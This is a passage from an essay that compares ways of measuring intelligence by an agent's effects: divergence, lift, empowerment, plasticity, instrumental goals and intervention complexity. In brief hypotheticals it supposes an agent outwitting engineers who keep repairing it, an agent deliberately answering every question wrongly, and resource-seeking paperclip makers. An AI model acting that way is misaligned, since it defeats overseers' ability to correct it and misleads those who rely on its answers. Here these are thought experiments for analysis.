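Scott Garrabrant has suggested a compromise that starts from the divergence and uses preferences only to discount unnecessary change. It scores an agent by the smallest change to the baseline that would have served its goal equally well. Suppose an agent in the eight worlds likes states 3 and 4 equally but always steers to 3. The divergence is 3 bits, but landing in either state would have been as good and required only 2 bits, so the agent's score is 2 bits.

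Without any reference to preferences, the measure reduces to the plain divergence, or to the entropy reduction that Touchette and Lloyd studied. The problem of the jammed machines then returns, because neither measure distinguishes an outcome that an agent aimed at from one that a stuck button produced. An evaluator who doesn't want to use the agent's preferences needs another way to rule out outcomes that don't deserve credit.

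### The thermodynamic measure

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence as the "lawful amplification of rare but valid futures". A future is a trajectory, the whole course of events and not just the end state. It is rare if it would be unlikely under passive dynamics, the baseline, and valid if it satisfies the constraints of the domain.

The evaluator selects a set $V$ of valid trajectories whose total baseline probability is some small number $\delta$. If the system's behaviour gives the set a probability of $P(V)$, its intelligence is the proportional increase, or lift:

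$$I = \frac{P(V)-\delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose that only trajectories ending in state 3 are valid in the eight worlds, so $\delta$ is 1/8. The steering agent has a lift of (1 − 1/8) ÷ 1/8 = 7 in every world. The jammed machine has a lift of 7 in world 3 and −1 in the other seven, for an average of zero. The agent's optimisation power can be calculated from its lift as $\log_2(7+1) = 3$, if the valid set replaces the set of outcomes it prefers.

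Chattopadhyay proves that a large enough shift of probability toward a rare set requires a divergence from the baseline. If the set's probability rises from $\delta$ to $p$, then

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0) \ge p\log_2\frac{p}{\delta} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-\delta}.$$

But lift is a ratio, so it can be high even when the divergence is tiny. A system that raises the probability of a valid set from one in a billion to one in a million has a lift of 999. Its divergence could be less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit, and the valid futures would still almost never happen. By comparison, the agent that reaches state 3 every time has a lift of only 7.

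Lifts vary so widely that the paper takes the logarithm twice to fit them on one scale:

$$\Lambda = \log_{10}\bigl(\log_{10}(I+1)+1\bigr).$$

| System | Lift $I$ | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Passive gas | 0 | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Controller that repeats its correction 7 to 10 times | 127 to 1,023 | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Demon sorting 100 gas particles | 70 to 2.4 billion | 0.46 to 1.02 |
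| GPT-5 writing sentences | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.17 |
| Expert human writing sentences | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.20 |
| Demon sorting 1 mm³ of air | about 10 to the power 10¹⁵ | 14.7 to 15.4 |

The demons are versions of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches the particles of a gas and opens a gate for the fast ones. This separates hot gas from cold, which would almost never happen by chance. The paper notes that the demon in a cubic millimetre of air follows the same rule as the one with 100 particles, and scores far higher only because it has more particles to sort. It also notes that its figures leave out the resources the demons would need to measure and remember.

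Chattopadhyay also argues that high lift requires a system to simulate the world with itself inside it. In the paper's main theorem, $\hat\Phi$ is the share of the rare valid futures that the system identifies in its simulation, weighted by baseline probability. If the system can multiply the probability of a future by at most $\alpha$, its lift within that simulation is at most $(\alpha-1)\hat\Phi$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 8 and $\hat\Phi$ is 0.5, the limit is 3.5.

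The theorem assumes that the system never raises the probability of a valid future that its simulation missed. A jammed machine can violate this assumption, because if state 0 is valid in world 0, the machine multiplies that state's probability by 8 there without simulating anything. The assumption therefore rules out machines that succeed by luck, and an observer who sees only a high lift can't conclude that a simulation produced it.

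### How the writing scores were calculated

To compare GPT-5 with a human writer, Chattopadhyay estimates that there are $5\times10^{21}$ interpretable English sentences of about 3 to 20 words and treats them as equally likely at baseline. The target set contains the 10 million sentences of a human canon, estimated as 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. A random sentence therefore has a probability of $2\times10^{-15}$ of being in the set.

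The paper assumes, without testing it, that a human expert who sets out to write exemplary sentences succeeds with a probability of about 1. Dividing 1 by $2\times10^{-15}$ gives the expert's score of $5\times10^{14}$.

To score GPT-5, Chattopadhyay compared 197 long pieces of its prose with 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older works. With everything but letters and spaces removed, GPT-5's prose had an estimated average entropy of 0.74 bits per character, and the books had 0.77. Over 100 characters, the 0.03-bit difference adds up to 3 bits, so GPT-5's estimated probability of hitting the target is one-eighth of the human's.

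This calculation does not measure the quality of GPT-5's sentences. Random letters and spaces have an entropy of 4.75 bits per character, so the same formula would give them a score about $2^{398}$ times higher than the human's. The paper describes its figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and leaves out a correction of unknown size. The gap is also small compared with the variation between texts, which has a standard deviation of 0.08 bits for GPT-5 and 0.12 for the books. So the table shows how to calculate a score, but it is not evidence that an expert human writes better than GPT-5.

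The paper also describes a version that would check whether outputs are valid, using either a classifier trained on good and bad outputs or a test such as a proof checker. It predicts that making a language model's word choices more random would at first raise the score, as the text became less generic, and then lower it as the text became incoherent. Testing this would be more informative than comparing entropies, because random letters have high entropy but would fail the check.

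### Who decides what is valid

Chattopadhyay says validity depends on the domain. In physics it means being physically possible, in biology it may mean staying alive, and in language it may mean being grammatical, coherent, accurate and relevant to the task. The paper regards having to choose a criterion as a condition for a meaningful measurement, not a defect.

A very broad criterion of validity excludes almost nothing. If an outcome only has to be physically possible, everything that happens is valid, and credit depends only on rarity. In the eight worlds with the passive baseline, the rare outcomes come from pressing any button except 0, and their total probability is 0.07. The machine jammed on 1 always produces a rare outcome, for a lift of 13.3. The steering agent produces one in every world except world 3, for an average lift of 11.5.

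A narrow criterion excludes noise and stuck buttons, but it also brings back a goal, because dividing outcomes into valid and invalid is a preference ordering with two ranks. This is clearest in the writing example, where someone had to decide that the target sentences must have qualities such as literary force, originality or memorability. A knowledge-seeking agent that wrote notes in a code only it could read would score badly by this standard, however much it had learned.

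Some criteria are less arbitrary than others. Most people who know the rules of logic would agree on whether a proof is correct, but they might disagree about which 2,000 books are great. Agreement about a criterion doesn't give the agent a reason to satisfy it, though. A system that could prove difficult theorems but preferred to study beetles would score zero on a test that counts correct proofs.

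In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) accepts that a thermodynamic measure needs a filter of this kind. Djordjevic argues that internal structure counts towards intelligence only if it is relevant to a system's viability, prediction and control, because otherwise a measure can't distinguish an intelligent system from one that is merely well ordered. Djordjevic also separates capability, or how well a system adapts across a reference set of environments, from how efficiently the system acquires useful structure. A trained system that has stopped learning can still have high capability.

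Djordjevic's filter would suit a knowledge-seeking agent better than a literary canon would, because knowledge often improves prediction. But usefulness still depends on a goal, and viability makes survival that goal, much like the intact heart in Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example. The evaluator also has to choose the reference set of environments, and that choice could change the ranking, as the choice of reference machine can for the Legg-Hutter measure.

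Lift measures how well a system achieves whatever outcomes the evaluator has declared valid, and it indicates the system's intelligence only if the system was trying to achieve them. It can therefore underrate the paperclip machine, as counting staples did. An evaluator could avoid choosing a goal for the system by measuring how many different outcomes the system could bring about, regardless of which it prefers.

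## Measuring control over the future

Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent could bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 and defined it as the largest amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future observations or the future state of the world. Hayashi and Takahashi treat it as something an agent might pursue, but an evaluator can also use it as a score. It requires no goal, and it needs no baseline because it compares the agent's possible actions with one another.

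### Actions as a channel to the future

Engineers rate a telephone line by its channel capacity, the most information it can carry from one end to the other. Empowerment treats the world as a line of this kind, with actions going in and later states coming out. For an agent in state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \bigl[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\bigr].$$

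Here $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action. The first entropy is high when many different states could come next. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which is noise.

If an agent can reliably reach $N$ distinct states, the second entropy is zero. The first is highest when all $N$ states are equally likely, so the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits. An agent that can reliably reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment. If an agent's actions do nothing, knowing the action doesn't help to predict the next state, so the two entropies are equal and the agent has 0 bits.

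Actions with the same result count only once. In Belikov's example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, so it has 2 bits in the central cell. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall. If those moves leave the agent where it is, it can reach only three states and has 1.58 bits.

Unreliable actions give an agent less control. A light switch that always works gives an agent 1 bit of control over the light. If the light does the opposite of what the agent chose one time in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits.

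The evaluator also has to decide how far ahead to look. On a large open grid, an agent can reach four cells in one move and nine in exactly two, so its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3.17.

### A fool and a genius at the same controls

In the example with eight worlds and eight buttons, the jammed machine and the agent that steers to state 3 both scored 3 bits within each world when measured by divergence from a random baseline. Empowerment distinguishes them, because the machine can reach only one state and so has 0 bits, while the agent could reach all eight and so has 3 bits.

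But suppose an engineer repairs the buttons and leaves the machine with a program that always presses 0. The machine now has 3 bits as well, although it behaves exactly as before.

The main objection to empowerment as a measure of intelligence is that it ignores how well the agent chooses its actions. Belikov notes that empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, but not on the policy. Philippe Capdepuy, who extended the concept in 2011, wrote that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered". A fool and a genius with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment, just as a telephone line has the same capacity whoever is speaking.

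An evaluator could try counting only the actions that the agent would choose. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call this actual empowerment, as opposed to potential empowerment, and illustrate the difference with an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has a lot of potential control over where it goes next. But in front of an open goal, a footballer who wants to score would choose only one option, so the actual empowerment is much lower.

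Having a purpose therefore lowers an agent's actual empowerment. The steering agent always presses the button that leads to state 3, so in any one world it has 0 bits of actual empowerment, the same as the program that always presses 0.

### What the agent believes its actions do

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. A well-informed agent and a poorly informed one can therefore have different subjective empowerment even in the same situation with the same available actions.

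An agent that doesn't know which of the eight worlds it is in expects every button to lead to each end state with probability 1/8. It therefore has 0 bits of subjective empowerment, although its objective empowerment is 3 bits. Pressing any button shows it which world it is in. If it then gets another turn, its subjective empowerment is also 3 bits.

Wilson and colleagues' main hypothesis is that exploration raises empowerment in this way. They illustrate it with a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is, but it cannot leave an arm after entering it.

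| Situation | Results the agent can choose between | Subjective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | See the cue, or take a 50/50 gamble in either arm | 1 bit |
| In either arm | The same observation whatever it does | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | See the cue again, get the cheese, or get the shock | 1.58 bits |

At the start, going left and going right count as a single option because the agent expects the same gamble from both. After the cue, it knows what each arm contains and has three options.

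The example shows how knowledge can give an agent more control, but the result depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, which makes 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start and the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about. That would make the measure depend on the agent's goals, which is a problem for an evaluator who is trying not to rely on them.

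A more serious problem is that subjective empowerment depends on how much control the agent believes it has, and the agent may be wrong. An agent that is certain it is in world 0 has 3 bits of subjective empowerment even if it is in world 5. It would then press button 3 to reach state 3, but end up in state 0. A gambler who believes that a way of throwing dice controls the result would also have high subjective empowerment.

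Wilson and colleagues use the term "true empowerment" for what an agent can actually do, given its beliefs and preferences, but they have no practical definition of it. One could approximate it by assigning the agent a random target in a random world and measuring the mutual information between the target and the end state. An agent that recognises its world would always reach the target and score 3 bits. The agent that always believes it is in world 0 and the program that always presses 0 would both score 0 bits.

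However, this test works only if the agent accepts the targets. A paperclip maker might be able to reach thousands of states with no paperclips in them, but would refuse to. As before, an evaluator could test the planner by itself only if the agent stored its goal separately.

### Skills, and a house in Crafter

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, developed a method that works much like the test with targets. Instead of a target, the agent receives a code $z$ that selects one of its skills. Each skill is a complete policy, so the agent can react to what happens while carrying it out. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the code and a later state,

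$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $S_+$ is a state reached some random number of steps later. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve from the same start.

Effective empowerment depends on what the agent has learned to do. An agent with four skills that reliably lead to four different states has 2 bits of effective empowerment. If it learns to reach 16 states reliably, it has 4 bits, even though its body and surroundings haven't changed. This partly answers the objection about the fool and the genius.

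Ji and colleagues set out to build agents that seek empowerment, not to measure intelligence. Empowerment can't be calculated exactly in large worlds, so they train a classifier to guess which skill the agent used from where it started and where it ended up. The classifier can guess well only if the skills lead to recognisably different futures, so its success gives a lower bound on empowerment. They then train a second policy to find states where this estimate is high. In each training episode, this policy moves the agent to a promising state, and one of the skills takes over from there.

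They tested the method in simulated worlds:

- A four-legged robot called Ant moved to the middle of its arena, where it had the most room to go in different directions.
- When only the position of a ball counted, the robot went to the ball and its skills kicked it in different directions.
- A robotic gripper moved behind a group of three blocks and stayed close to them, and its skills knocked them in different directions.

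Two earlier methods for maximising empowerment mostly failed to do these things.

The hardest test was Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. After a billion steps of training, the agent typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt. The best previously reported result for agents exploring without outside rewards was about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make other tools. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, because an agent loses all empowerment when it dies.

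Early in training, the agent also built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a single training run, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. But the agent's other behaviour went beyond self-preservation. A comparison agent rewarded simply for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

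The researchers didn't reward the agent for achievements, but they still influenced what it learned. In Crafter, they measured empowerment only as control over the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent might have gained empowerment from a skill that lowered its own health. Many of the achievements involve collecting or making things, so measuring control over the inventory also steered the agent towards them.

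The choice of variables matters in the other worlds too. When Ji and colleagues counted all 42 of Ant's variables, including its joint angles, one version of the method produced tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart. The robot's estimated empowerment was high, but it did nothing meaningful, so they also checked outside measures such as the distance to the ball.

Effective empowerment has the same limitation as the test with targets when used as a general score for agents: it applies only to an agent that has learned to carry out a skill when given the skill's code. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to learn this, and training it to do so would change its behaviour. The success in Crafter of agents that pursue empowerment is better evidence that empowerment is useful to pursue than that it measures the intelligence of agents with other goals.

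### Plasticity

An evaluator could also check whether an agent uses what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They measure it with directed information, which adds up how much the observations so far help predict each action when the earlier actions are already known.

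Suppose a random draw decides which of the eight worlds an agent is in, and the agent can see the result. The steering agent presses a different button in each world, so it has 3 bits of plasticity, while the program that always presses 0 has none. Plasticity shows that an agent responds to its observations, but it doesn't show that the agent responds well. An agent that presses button 0 in world 0, button 1 in world 1 and so on also has 3 bits, even though it isn't steering towards anything.

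Abel and colleagues' main result is that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and the environment's plasticity equals the agent's empowerment over it. This holds because the model treats both as systems that receive and send signals. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. As Alice's pile of chips grows, she can make more different bets, which gives her more ways to influence Bob.

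They also prove that an agent can't have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same period, because the two can't add up to more than the signals between the agent and its environment can carry. If the agent and environment exchange 100 yes-or-no signals, plasticity and empowerment can total at most about 100 bits. An agent might alternate between periods of learning from the world and periods of controlling it.

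Their example of this trade-off is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. Plasticity is highest in the room at one end, where the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. Empowerment is highest in the room at the other end, where the mouse fully controls the light.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. This test would distinguish agents from other systems, but it couldn't be used to rank agents by intelligence.

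### Getting what almost any goal requires

Another proposal scores an agent on what it actually obtains. It defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as energy, safety and knowledge, which are useful for almost any final goal. "Tends to" means that the evaluator considers many possible environments, as Legg and Hutter do, so that an agent with a good strategy doesn't lose credit for bad luck.

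The definition treats the paperclip maker and the staple maker fairly, since both might learn to harness the nuclear energy of stars and would differ mainly in what they eventually made with it. It also distinguishes the genius from the fool, even if they start with the same options, because the genius will use those options to gain more energy and knowledge.

The proposal doesn't include a formula, but one option is to score the state an agent reaches by how useful it would be for a goal chosen at random afterwards. If each possible outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of $N$ reachable outcomes is worth $N/(N+1)$ on average. A state with one reachable outcome scores 0.5, and a state with nine scores 0.9. Whoever uses the state knows the goal before choosing an outcome, so having more options raises the score. Averaging over utilities that the agent never sees would instead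 give every policy the same score.

This formula raises two further questions. The first is when to measure. A paperclip maker would score high while collecting resources and low after turning them all into paperclips. The second is how to draw the random goals. Goals that look evenly spread in one description of the world can look very uneven in another. For instance, someone who knew only Newton's physics might think an agent with a typical goal in quantum physics had a strange preference for certain arrangements of matter.

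The agent's goal can also affect its score. An impatient agent may neglect energy and other resources because they take time to become useful. Suppose an agent can make one paperclip per step, or spend ten steps building a factory that then makes 100 per step. An agent that gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before values the factory about 35 times as much as working by hand. An agent that gives each step half the weight of the one before values the factory only about a tenth as much as working by hand. Both agents may plan perfectly, but the impatient one never builds the factory and gets a lower score.

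Extreme patience doesn't guarantee a high score either. A maximally patient agent might spend most of its resources on unlikely ways to prevent the heat death of the universe.

An agent that wants to stop existing as soon as possible scores even worse. It might need great ingenuity to get past engineers who kept repairing it, but success would leave it with no energy, safety or knowledge. This matters for the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, and this definition makes the wish to die one of them, however well the agent plans.

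Other goals can raise an agent's score. Imagine agents that believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in certain patterns. By chance, some of them want patterns that are working quantum computers. These agents gain a powerful tool that the others lack, although they don't understand it and don't plan any better. Agents that liked to build varied and interesting things would also be more likely to discover quantum effects.

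A knowledge-seeking agent probably has one of these favourable goals. Knowledge is a convergent instrumental goal, and the agent would often need energy and safety to get more of it. This definition may therefore overestimate the agent's intelligence, which the Legg-Hutter measure can underestimate. Whether it does would depend on what kind of knowledge counted. An agent that memorised the position of every grain of sand on a beach would gain many bits, but few of them would help with other goals.

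Critics of the proposal object that instrumental goals exist only when an agent has later turns in which to use what it gains. A system that has to answer a single maths question gains nothing by collecting energy first. They argue that single-turn games are the general case and repeated games are a special case. A tendency to achieve instrumental goals might then be a consequence of intelligence, and a way to measure it in some settings, but not a definition of it.

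A defender of the measure can reply that the agents people worry about, such as ones that might invent new technology, act over many turns. Scoring single answers by accuracy also brings back the original problem, because a system that deliberately answered every question wrongly would get the lowest score. But this reply only shows why the measure is useful, not what makes one single-turn agent more intelligent than another.

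A further objection is that weak agents may have few goals in common. Two animals with equal abilities can control completely different parts of their surroundings, one by digging and the other by flying. Only very capable agents control so much of the world that their goals begin to overlap. The definition therefore works best for comparing agents that are already powerful.

### Intervention complexity

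In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) keeps the Legg-Hutter measure but replaces its arbitrary rewards with one intended to come naturally from the environment itself. The proposed reward is based on the resources needed to bring a state about.

The resource is a function $\rho$, which could be the length of a program, its running time or the energy it uses. Each choice of $\rho$ gives a different version of intervention complexity, and McCane argues that each version can serve as a universal reward. The measure has five properties, which McCane calls environment-derivedness, universality, minimality, sensitivity and achievement preference. Environment-derivedness is the main difference from Legg and Hutter's approach, in which someone has to specify the reward from outside.

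A robot in a maze illustrates why the choice of resource matters. One room is at the end of a straight corridor, 100 steps long. Another is only 20 steps away, but each step can go in any of four directions and the route has no pattern. The first room takes five times as many actions to reach, but the second takes a longer program, because "go right 100 times" is a very short program, while a list of 20 unpredictable directions takes 40 bits. If reward increases with the amount of the resource needed to reach a state, the choice of resource determines which room earns more reward.

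McCane then measures intelligence in two dimensions. Competence is how well an agent performs compared with the best an oracle could do. Learning efficiency is how quickly its competence improves with experience. A single score would hide the difference between a factory robot with a perfect fixed routine, which would have high competence but not improve, and a child, who might start far behind the robot but improve quickly.

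McCane's separation theorem proves that whether a computer can calculate intervention complexity depends on the choice of resource. If the resource is the number of actions, a program can calculate it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No program can calculate it if the resource is program length and there is no oracle.

The difference between the complexity with and without the oracle measures how much information the agent would have to learn. For example, suppose a safe has a six-digit combination. If an oracle can supply the combination, a short program can open the safe by looking it up and entering it. Without the oracle, the program must contain the combination, which adds about 20 bits that an agent would have to find out for itself.

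McCane's reward would remove one source of arbitrariness from the Legg-Hutter measure, since the evaluator would no longer choose which states were good. But an agent would still be scored on a reward that might be irrelevant to its goal, even if that reward came entirely from the environment. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent would go to the room at the end of the corridor only if there was something to learn there or on the way.

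### Whether the choice of resource is a value judgement

McCane's claim that intervention complexity needs no normative input from outside is true only once someone has chosen which resource to measure. Each resource gives a different reward, and nothing in the maze determines whether to count actions, bits or joules. McCane calls this choice an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some kinds of solution over others.

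Even a physical resource such as energy can be counted in more than one way. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule, or how much control an agent gets for the energy it uses. An evaluator has to decide whether to count all the energy or only the extra energy that the actions require. The made-up robots below show how much this choice can matter.

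| | Empowerment | Energy when idle | Extra energy to act | Bits per joule, all energy | Bits per joule, extra energy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 3 bits | 90 J | 10 J | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Robot B | 2 bits | 20 J | 20 J | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Robot B is more efficient if all the energy counts, and robot A is more efficient if only the extra energy does. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore describe their results as "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and ask evaluators to state what they counted. They make a similar point about learning. If an agent receives blank memory from outside and nobody counts the energy used to prepare it, the measured energy for storing information could in principle be close to zero.

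Counting actions has the same difficulty. If an engineer redesigns a robot so that "press the button" becomes "reach out" and then "push", each button press takes two actions instead of one, although the robot moves exactly as before.

Choosing a resource is therefore a value judgement whenever the scores rank agents, because it determines which resource use counts against an agent. It is a more limited judgement than choosing a goal, because there are only a few plausible resources and an evaluator can repeat the calculation with each of them to see whether the ranking changes. Sometimes the situation also determines which resource to use. A rover on Mars with a small battery has to save energy, whatever it is trying to do. No resource has that priority for an agent that could be anywhere and want anything. Action counts are easy to compute, but that is only a practical reason to choose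 them.

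## Large effects without intelligence, and intelligence without large effects

An effect-based measure works only if an agent's intelligence is linked to how much it changes the world. That link can fail in both directions. An asteroid can wipe out most species on Earth without any intelligence, and an astronomer can understand the stars without affecting them. Such cases are good tests because we already know which systems are intelligent. Unless they come from a named work, the scores below are inferences from the definitions, and the numbers are illustrative.

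### An asteroid and a self-copying molecule

Suppose the baseline probability of a mass extinction this year is one in 100 million. An asteroid that makes a mass extinction certain has a divergence of 26.6 bits. An evaluator who assumed that the asteroid wanted an extinction would also give it 26.6 bits of optimisation power. The asteroid's empowerment is zero, because it has no actions to choose between.

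Pooling lowers the asteroid's score. Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrived an hour later would miss. Suppose an evaluator considers eight arrival times, an hour apart, and the asteroid hits at only one of them. The pooled probability of an extinction is then 1/8, and the divergence falls from 26.6 bits to 2.8. An equally destructive missile that could correct its course would hit every time, so its divergence would stay at 26.6 bits.

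A molecule that copies itself is a harder case. *Seq Rerun The First World Takeover*, which summarises one of Yudkowsky's posts, describes how a couple of molecules had consequences that would have seemed absurd to predict, although they had no particularly good way of optimising anything. If such a molecule doubled every day and its ingredients did not run out, there would be about 10³⁰ copies after 100 days. This would happen in every pond that contained the ingredients, so pooling across those ponds would not lower the score.

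The definition based on convergent instrumental goals would also overrate the molecule, since its copies collect matter and energy. A defender could reply that the molecule does this only in a narrow range of chemical conditions, while an intelligent agent would find energy in many kinds of places. The molecule's score therefore depends on how many ponds without its ingredients are in the evaluator's set of test environments.

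Comparing Earth with and without the first such molecule also gives the molecule credit for everything living things have done since, including every human invention. An evaluator could avoid this by counting only the first year's effects, but then a patient agent would lose the credit it deserves for a long-term plan.

### A river machine and a sneeze

A hypothetical machine has eight buttons, each of which diverts a river into a different valley. If nobody touches the machine, the river has a one-in-a-million chance of taking each new course. An engineer always presses the button for the valley that needs water most, which is the same one every time. A toddler presses a button at random.

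| | Divergence from an idle machine | Divergence from random pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 19.9 bits | 3 bits |
| Toddler | 16.9 bits | 0 bits |

With an idle machine as the baseline, the toddler gets 85% of the engineer's score. With either baseline, the engineer leads by 3 bits, the information needed to pick one button out of eight. The other 16.9 bits of the engineer's score come from the machine, and using random pressing as the baseline removes them. Empowerment is the same for both, because either could press any of the eight buttons.

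A person can have large effects through other people, just as through a machine. *The Mistake of Conflating Intelligence and Power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from one person's ability to scheme. A president who ordered engineers to divert a river would have a large effect whether the order was wise or random.

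A small act can have a large effect without any machine. The weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in the air grow quickly. If a disturbance doubled in size every day, it would grow from a millimetre to 1,000 kilometres in about 30 days. Suppose 1,024 weather patterns are equally likely on a date next month. Given the exact state of the air today, a sneeze leads to one particular pattern, which is a divergence of 10 bits from the baseline.

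But nobody knows the exact state of the air. When we average over all the states it could be in, every pattern is as likely with the sneeze as without it, so the pooled score is 0 bits. As with the jammed machine, the missing bits are information about the starting state. A being that could measure every molecule and time its sneezes to produce the same pattern from any starting state would have a pooled score of 10 bits, so pooling gives sensible scores in both cases.

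Empowerment is a worse measure of intelligence here. If a person could move in 1,024 slightly different ways and each led to a different weather pattern next month, they would have 10 bits of empowerment over that month's weather. But their subjective empowerment would be zero, because they would assign the same probabilities to the patterns whichever way they moved.

### A rich person and a poor one

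The post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises a similar problem for Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition. A billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments but wouldn't make them more intelligent.

One reply in the comments is that the formal measure avoids the problem because money is part of the state of the world. An agent brings only its way of choosing actions to each environment. Every agent faces the same set of environments, some of which make it rich and others poor. This reply is correct for the Legg-Hutter measure, which treats even the agent's body as part of the environment.

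Effect-based measures lack this protection when an evaluator applies them to real people. Suppose two people plan equally well, but the poor one can afford eight different projects and the rich one 1,024. The poor person has 3 bits of empowerment and the rich one has 10. The definition based on instrumental goals also gives the rich person a higher score if it counts the resources each person holds. The evaluator can correct for the difference in wealth by testing each person in both positions, which gives both an average of 6.5 bits.

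To swap their positions, the evaluator has to decide what belongs to the person and what belongs to the position. Money clearly belongs to the position, but the post's author points out that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person just as intelligence does. Knowledge is also hard to classify, because knowing when each US president was born usually counts towards intelligence but helps in far fewer situations than a billion dollars would. The author suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, while wealth mainly helps it carry them out. This distinction is useful, but it depends on what happens inside the agent, so an evaluator can't apply it by measuring effects alone.

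Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is always a choice. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. They conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame, which is a set of choices about where the boundary is, what causes the system's actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting.

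They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, a score can still be useful. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but two observers who use the same frame will agree on it. Likewise, for a fair comparison, the evaluator has to draw the boundary the same way for everyone.

### An astronomer who only watches

Every night, an astronomer receives an alert identifying which of eight patches of sky contains a new supernova, and points a telescope at that patch. The light left the star long ago, so nothing the astronomer does can affect the explosion. The stars' divergence from their expected course is 0 bits, whether measured in each world separately or pooled across worlds, and the astronomer's empowerment over them is also 0 bits.

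But the astronomer may learn a great deal. If the observations settle 20 yes-or-no questions about how stars explode, each with equally likely answers, the astronomer gains 20 bits of information. The asteroid changes nearly everything on Earth but learns nothing. A high score for seeking knowledge therefore doesn't imply a high score for changing the world, or vice versa.

An effect-based measure could count the astronomer's notebook as a change to the world. Compared with random notes, a notebook with the correct answers to all 20 questions has a divergence of 20 bits. But the correct answers depend on which world the astronomer is in. If an evaluator pools the notebooks from all the worlds, every set of answers is equally common and the score falls to zero. Pooling removes the effect of luck from the score, but here it also removes the effect of knowledge. Without pooling, an automatic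 telescope that recorded the same answers would score as well as the astronomer.

Measuring an astronomer's effects works better if we include effects on what the astronomer sees. Suppose the astronomer chooses one of eight patches of sky to observe each night. If the patches look different, this choice gives the astronomer 3 bits of empowerment over the next observation. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero for any goal that concerns only the stars, because the astronomer can't affect them, but it is 3 bits a night for the goal of seeing a supernova in one of the patches.

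Another defence is that knowledge gives the astronomer the potential to change the world. An astronomer who spotted an approaching asteroid could warn people in time to deflect it. But most facts about distant supernovae have no such use, and a knowledge-seeking agent would value them anyway.

### A guard, an agent that holds back and a wrong answer

Suppose a painting in an unguarded museum would have a 1/16 chance of lasting the year. A guard who always keeps it safe has an effect of 4 bits. In a quiet town where the painting would have a 99% chance of lasting the year anyway, the same guard would have an effect of only 0.01 bits.

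A strong lock that always kept thieves out would also score 4 bits. Testing against different kinds of thieves might distinguish the lock from the guard. The lock can't stop someone who has stolen the key, but the guard might recognise that person as a thief.

The problem is worse for an agent that chooses to do nothing. Suppose someone at the river machine sees that every new course would flood a village, and leaves all eight buttons alone. The effect is practically zero compared with an idle machine. It is 3.17 bits compared with a random choice between the eight buttons and doing nothing, but an unattended machine would get the same score. Empowerment distinguishes the person from an unattended machine, but not from a toddler at the controls. An evaluator who sees only the unchanged river can't tell whether someone used good judgement or nobody was there.

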